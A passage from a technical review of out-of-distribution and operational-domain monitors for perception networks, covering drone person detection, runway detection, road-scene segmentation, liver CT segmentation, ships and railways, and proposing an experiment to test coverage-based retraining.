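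The flights also sampled little of the domain. All of those inside it were nominally at 5 m/s with a vertical camera, so they hardly tested speeds up to 10 m/s or tilts up to 10 degrees. There were no flights at heights between 40 and 80 m, so the results would fit an upper limit of 45 m or 70 m as well as the declared 50 m. Torens and colleagues had set the limits from the available data and their own judgment, and the flights did not test whether those limits were in the right place. All the flights were over one small part of one airfield with a uniform background. The training set included pictures from the team's earlier test flights, which may have made the site easier for the network than a new one.

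On the last flight, the team tested the image properties by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a sensor fault. Brightness, saturation and entropy looked much the same as on other flights, but the edge measure stayed at or below 0.01 with the tape and at or above 0.1 without it. Any threshold between those values would have caught every blurred image. However, the test compared separate flights and covered only one strength of one kind of blur.

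The taped flight met every declared flight limit, so its images count as inside the domain under the team's sorting rule. Its blurred images may account for some of the missed people, but the paper gives no separate recall for that flight.

Torens and colleagues write that monitors of this kind could also help find a model's limits during training, but the flights tested them only for rejection, measuring how much better the results looked after filtering. The filtering did not affect how the aircraft flew because the team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot.

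### Three monitors on runway images

Dario and colleagues compared three kinds of monitor on their runway network:

- A domain monitor checks the aircraft's recorded position and attitude against the approach cone.
- A distribution monitor checks the four image properties against their ranges in the training data.
- A model-scope monitor checks the network's last internal values for each box it draws against the ranges seen in correct detections.

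The first two can work before the network runs, but the third needs its output. The team trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images and tested it on the 2,212 images described earlier, each showing one runway. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or drew a false box, and they required an overlap of 0.7, which is stricter than DLR's threshold. The network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images.

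The three measures are all shares of the whole test set. Safety gain is the share of images that the network got wrong and the monitor rejected, residual hazard is the share it got wrong and the monitor accepted, and availability cost is the share it got right and the monitor rejected. With all three monitors in place, the safety gain was 0.097 and the residual hazard 0.105, so the monitors caught about half of the network's errors. The availability cost was 0.311, so they also rejected nearly a third of all images unnecessarily.

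The same results look weaker when set against the number of images rejected.

| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| Domain and distribution | 34.9% | 37% | 19.5% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch the same share of errors as the share of images it rejected. The domain and distribution monitors did hardly better than that. Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better, catching 20 percent of the errors while rejecting 10.6 percent of the images.

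Each monitor caught errors that the other two missed, about 60 images for the domain monitor and about 50 for each of the others. Dario and colleagues take this, and the nearly additive gains, as evidence that the three kinds of monitor complement one another. But three monitors that rejected images independently at random, at the same rates as the real ones, would together have caught about 42 percent of the errors, against the 48 percent observed. Most of the apparent complementarity on these images therefore comes from rejecting more of them.

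The case for separate monitors is stronger on damaged images. The team altered all 2,212 images in five ways at three strengths, giving fifteen altered test sets. The table shows some of the sets not yet discussed and repeats heavy noise to include the model-scope figure.

| Alteration | Network's error rate | Flagged by distribution monitor | Flagged by model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 11% |
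| Brightness, heavy | 61% | 100% | 30% |
| Defocus blur, light | 25% | 34% | 14% |
| Defocus blur, medium | 42% | 100% | 21% |
| Fog, light | 24% | 40% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, light | 27% | 20% | 14% |
| Frosted blur, heavy | 41% | 72% | 19% |
| Random noise, light | 32% | 100% | 15% |
| Random noise, heavy | 82% | 100% | 13% |

The domain monitor could not react to any of these alterations, because they left the recorded position and attitude unchanged. This was true even of the fog, which the declared domain explicitly excludes. The data set does not record the weather, so the domain monitor could check only the approach cone, and only the distribution monitor could catch the violation.

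The model-scope monitor did badly on images with heavy noise. The error rate was 36 percent on the images it rejected and 89 percent on those it accepted, so relying on it would have raised the error rate. A likely reason is that the network often outputs no box for a noisy image, so the monitor has nothing to score.

When frosted blur increased from medium to heavy, the distribution monitor's flag rate rose from 19 to 72 percent, but the network's error rate rose only from 39 to 41 percent.

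When its results are compared by group, however, this trial comes closest to a planted-gap test of the vehicle trials that used a separate detector on the images themselves. The training set was clear-weather synthetic imagery, and 13 of the 15 altered sets had flag rates of at least 34 percent, far above the usual 19 percent. A tester comparing groups would have noticed those 13 and missed the other two, light and medium frosted blur. Dario and colleagues did not present the results this way, and their alterations, like the simulated rain discussed earlier, change the whole image.

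The team dropped a third of its training images because the domain check, not the detector, showed that they were outside the declared domain. The network's error rate was 22 percent on test images outside the cone and just under 20 percent on those inside, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The team did not train a second network on the full set for comparison, so it is unknown whether dropping the images helped.

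The team excluded the public test set's real landing footage because the network had been trained only on synthetic images. It concluded that monitors rejecting this many good images are not ready for safety-critical use.

### Road scenes

A segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) took three such networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes mostly from German cities. They ran the networks on new Cityscapes images and on three other collections: KITTI-360 from Karlsruhe, Audi's A2D2 from south-east Germany, and BDD100K from the United States and Israel.

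For each pixel, the team computed the Mahalanobis distance between the network's 19 class outputs and the typical outputs for the class it had chosen, and rejected pixels whose distance exceeded a threshold. They defined risk as 1 minus the intersection over union. If a network labels 80 car pixels correctly, misses 10 and wrongly labels 10 other pixels as car, the intersection over union is 80/100 and the risk is 20 percent. Their example safety requirement was a risk of at most 15 percent with at least half of the pixels kept.

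The results for the network that coped best with unfamiliar collections show the price in pixels.

| Test images | Risk with all pixels | Pixels kept at 15 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new images | 19% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, validation set | 25% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 31% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 43% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 43% | 0.07% |

On KITTI-360, rejecting 6.5 percent of the pixels cut the risk by ten percentage points, a good trade-off. On the American images, the network would have had to reject nearly all pixels to reach a low risk, and keeping half of them left the risk at about 29 percent. The distance still separated correct pixels from wrong ones to some degree, with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.88 on Cityscapes. For one of the other networks, stricter thresholds sometimes raised the risk because they removed correct pixels first.

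Even these figures are optimistic, because the team tried 60 thresholds between the lowest and highest distance in each image, which it says is infeasible on the road. Rejecting a pixel also doesn't remove the danger, since the car still has to drive through whatever is there.

A network called PSPNet scored best on new Cityscapes images, with 82 percent intersection over union against 81 percent for the network in the table. On the American images, PSPNet scored 47 percent and the network in the table scored 57 percent. A developer who chose between them by their Cityscapes scores would have picked the one that did worse on the American images.

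The collections in the table differ in more than place, so the scores don't show only where the training data run out. A2D2 splits some classes more finely, so a network can lose points for calling cobblestones "road". Some BDD100K cameras don't face straight ahead, and KITTI-360's images are much wider. Henriksson and colleagues name these differences as a threat to their own comparison. A coverage test on a real product can avoid most of them by using one camera and one set of labelling rules.

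The study called a collection in-distribution if some threshold met both requirements. Because this criterion judges performance on labelled data, it comes closer to finding gaps in a domain than the DLR flights did, though it treats each whole collection as one very large cell. The team says it did not carry out the next step it proposes, which is to break the domain into parts, extend the training and test data for the weak ones, and restrict the domain where that fails. Henriksson's doctoral thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (2023), lists the study as a July 2023 conference paper and recommends testing detectors on more real-world scenarios.

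Chen and Wang worked entirely in CARLA, a driving simulator, for their thesis at Chalmers. They measured how far each image's features lay from the centre of the training data and found lower performance at greater distances. The distances were about 180 to 200 for images from a simulated downtown called Town10, about 220 to 260 for images from other simulated towns, and about 260 to 280 for unrelated photographs. They set the threshold for out-of-distribution images near 240, the middle of the range for the other towns.

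Fine-grained noise generally reduced performance more than blocky noise at the same distance, especially when the distance was small. A tester could therefore use the distance to rank conditions of the same kind, but not to determine an error rate.

The thesis may also have used reference data that did not match the network's training data. It describes a training set of 32,608 images from seven simulated maps, but its results treat Town10 as familiar and the other towns as unfamiliar. If the network did train on all seven maps, the detector was flagging places that were in its training set.

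In *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, Sämann and Gross (2023) came close to deliberately creating coverage gaps. They trained a segmentation network only on 2,392 simulated street scenes at dawn, then tested it on 1,775 other dawn scenes and 13,921 scenes in ten conditions absent from its training data, including night, fog, rain and winter. They use "domain" to mean the training data, not a declared set of conditions.

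Their detector is a second output branch that tries to redraw the input image from the network's own features. They measured the quality of the copy in decibels, as

10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error),

so an error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an error of 0.05 gives 13. Dawn scenes mostly scored between 18 and 22 and the others between 13 and 20. The overlap made single images impossible to sort reliably. Averaged over 50 consecutive images, the two groups separated completely.

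At the simulator's five images per second, a car takes ten seconds to collect 50 images, and at 100 km/h it travels 278 m in that time. A coverage test compares groups of images anyway, so the result is encouraging for that use. However, the ten missing conditions were simulated, and most of them changed the whole scene. The study also pooled all ten, so it doesn't show which were hardest to detect.

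The score did not predict accuracy. The network performed much worse on unfamiliar scenes overall, but among those scenes it was less accurate on images with better reconstructions. One possible reason is that dark scenes are hard to label but, like plain concrete, easy to reconstruct. A developer who ranked the ten conditions by this score and collected data for the most unfamiliar first might have started with the wrong ones.

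### Hospitals, ships and railways

There seems to be no published trial from 2025 or 2026 in medical imaging, shipping or rail in which a detector's output led a team to add training data or change the declared domain. A hospital trial came closest to real operation. Bennett, Woodland and colleagues (2026), in *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, tested six methods on a network that a cancer centre in Houston was already using to outline the liver in CT scans. They set thresholds on 400 patients and tested on 400 others, plus 100 from nearly 70 outside sites in seven countries. At least two of three readers judged 18 of the 500 outlines unusable without major editing.

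The best method compares the outlines from five versions of the network and measures how much of their surfaces agree to within 2 mm. It caught all 18 failures. With so few failures, the calculation used earlier for planted gaps shows only that it would catch at least 85 percent. The largest softmax probability caught 54 percent of the failures among the centre's own patients, and the energy score caught none of the five failures among patients from outside it.

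The best method also flagged more of the outside scans, which came from new scanners and patients, although the network worked about as well on them. Based on the published scores, the method flagged about 15 percent of the centre's own test scans and 27 percent of those from elsewhere. The network failed on 3 percent of the centre's scans (13 cases) and 5 percent of the outside scans (5 cases), and the average quality ratings were nearly identical.

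Bennett and colleagues found that the network's most common failure was cutting short an enlarged left lobe. Other failures involved cysts, tumours that had spread, or a distended stomach. A developer could count cases of these conditions in the training data and add more. Bennett and colleagues do not report retraining the network or restricting its use. They warn that after any update to the network, somebody may have to find a new set of failures by hand to reset the thresholds.

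*Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (2025) used learned models of a ship to predict whether its future state would be abnormal. The method beat two alternatives in most scenarios, though results varied between vessels. The paper leaves industrial case studies with real operating data to future work.

Rail is further behind. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a position paper from the train maker Alstom, that railways currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it. They consider it feasible to detect that inputs have drifted from the training data, but harder to act on the finding, because retraining a model can mean revising its declared domain as well, which is "costly and long". That may be one reason why published trials stop after flagging such inputs.

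### The missing experiment

The trials give the coverage test some support. Detectors that were unreliable on single images often showed clear differences between groups of images, as with the dawn scenes and 13 of the 15 altered runway sets. The trials also confirm the need for labels, since flag rates and error rates diverged on the runway, in the simulated streets and in the hospital. They hardly tested subtle gaps inside a domain, such as wet grass that looks much like dry grass. Nearly every missing condition that a detector found changed the whole image.

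No team has fully carried out the proposal by Hodge and colleagues, which is to use flags to decide what to change, make the change, and measure whether the model then covers more of its domain. The comparison of flagged and random images suggested earlier would test part of this. A fuller experiment would withhold several conditions from the training data and give two teams the same unlabelled test collection and labelling budget. One team would have a detector, and the other would count training images per cell and label a random sample. Each team would choose images to add, retrain the network, and measure its error rate in every cell on fresh images.

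The withheld conditions should include some that are on the parameter list, such as long approaches to a runway, and some that are not, such as a type of terrain around the airport, because a detector should help most with the unlisted ones.

The public runway set already records the aircraft's position and attitude for each image, and Dario and colleagues have published their code, so the main work left would be obtaining test images. To detect a difference between error rates of 20 and 15 percent four times out of five, each network needs about 900 independent test images from the withheld condition, or fewer if both networks are tested on the same images. The existing test set has only about two and a half times that many images, and they have to cover the whole domain.
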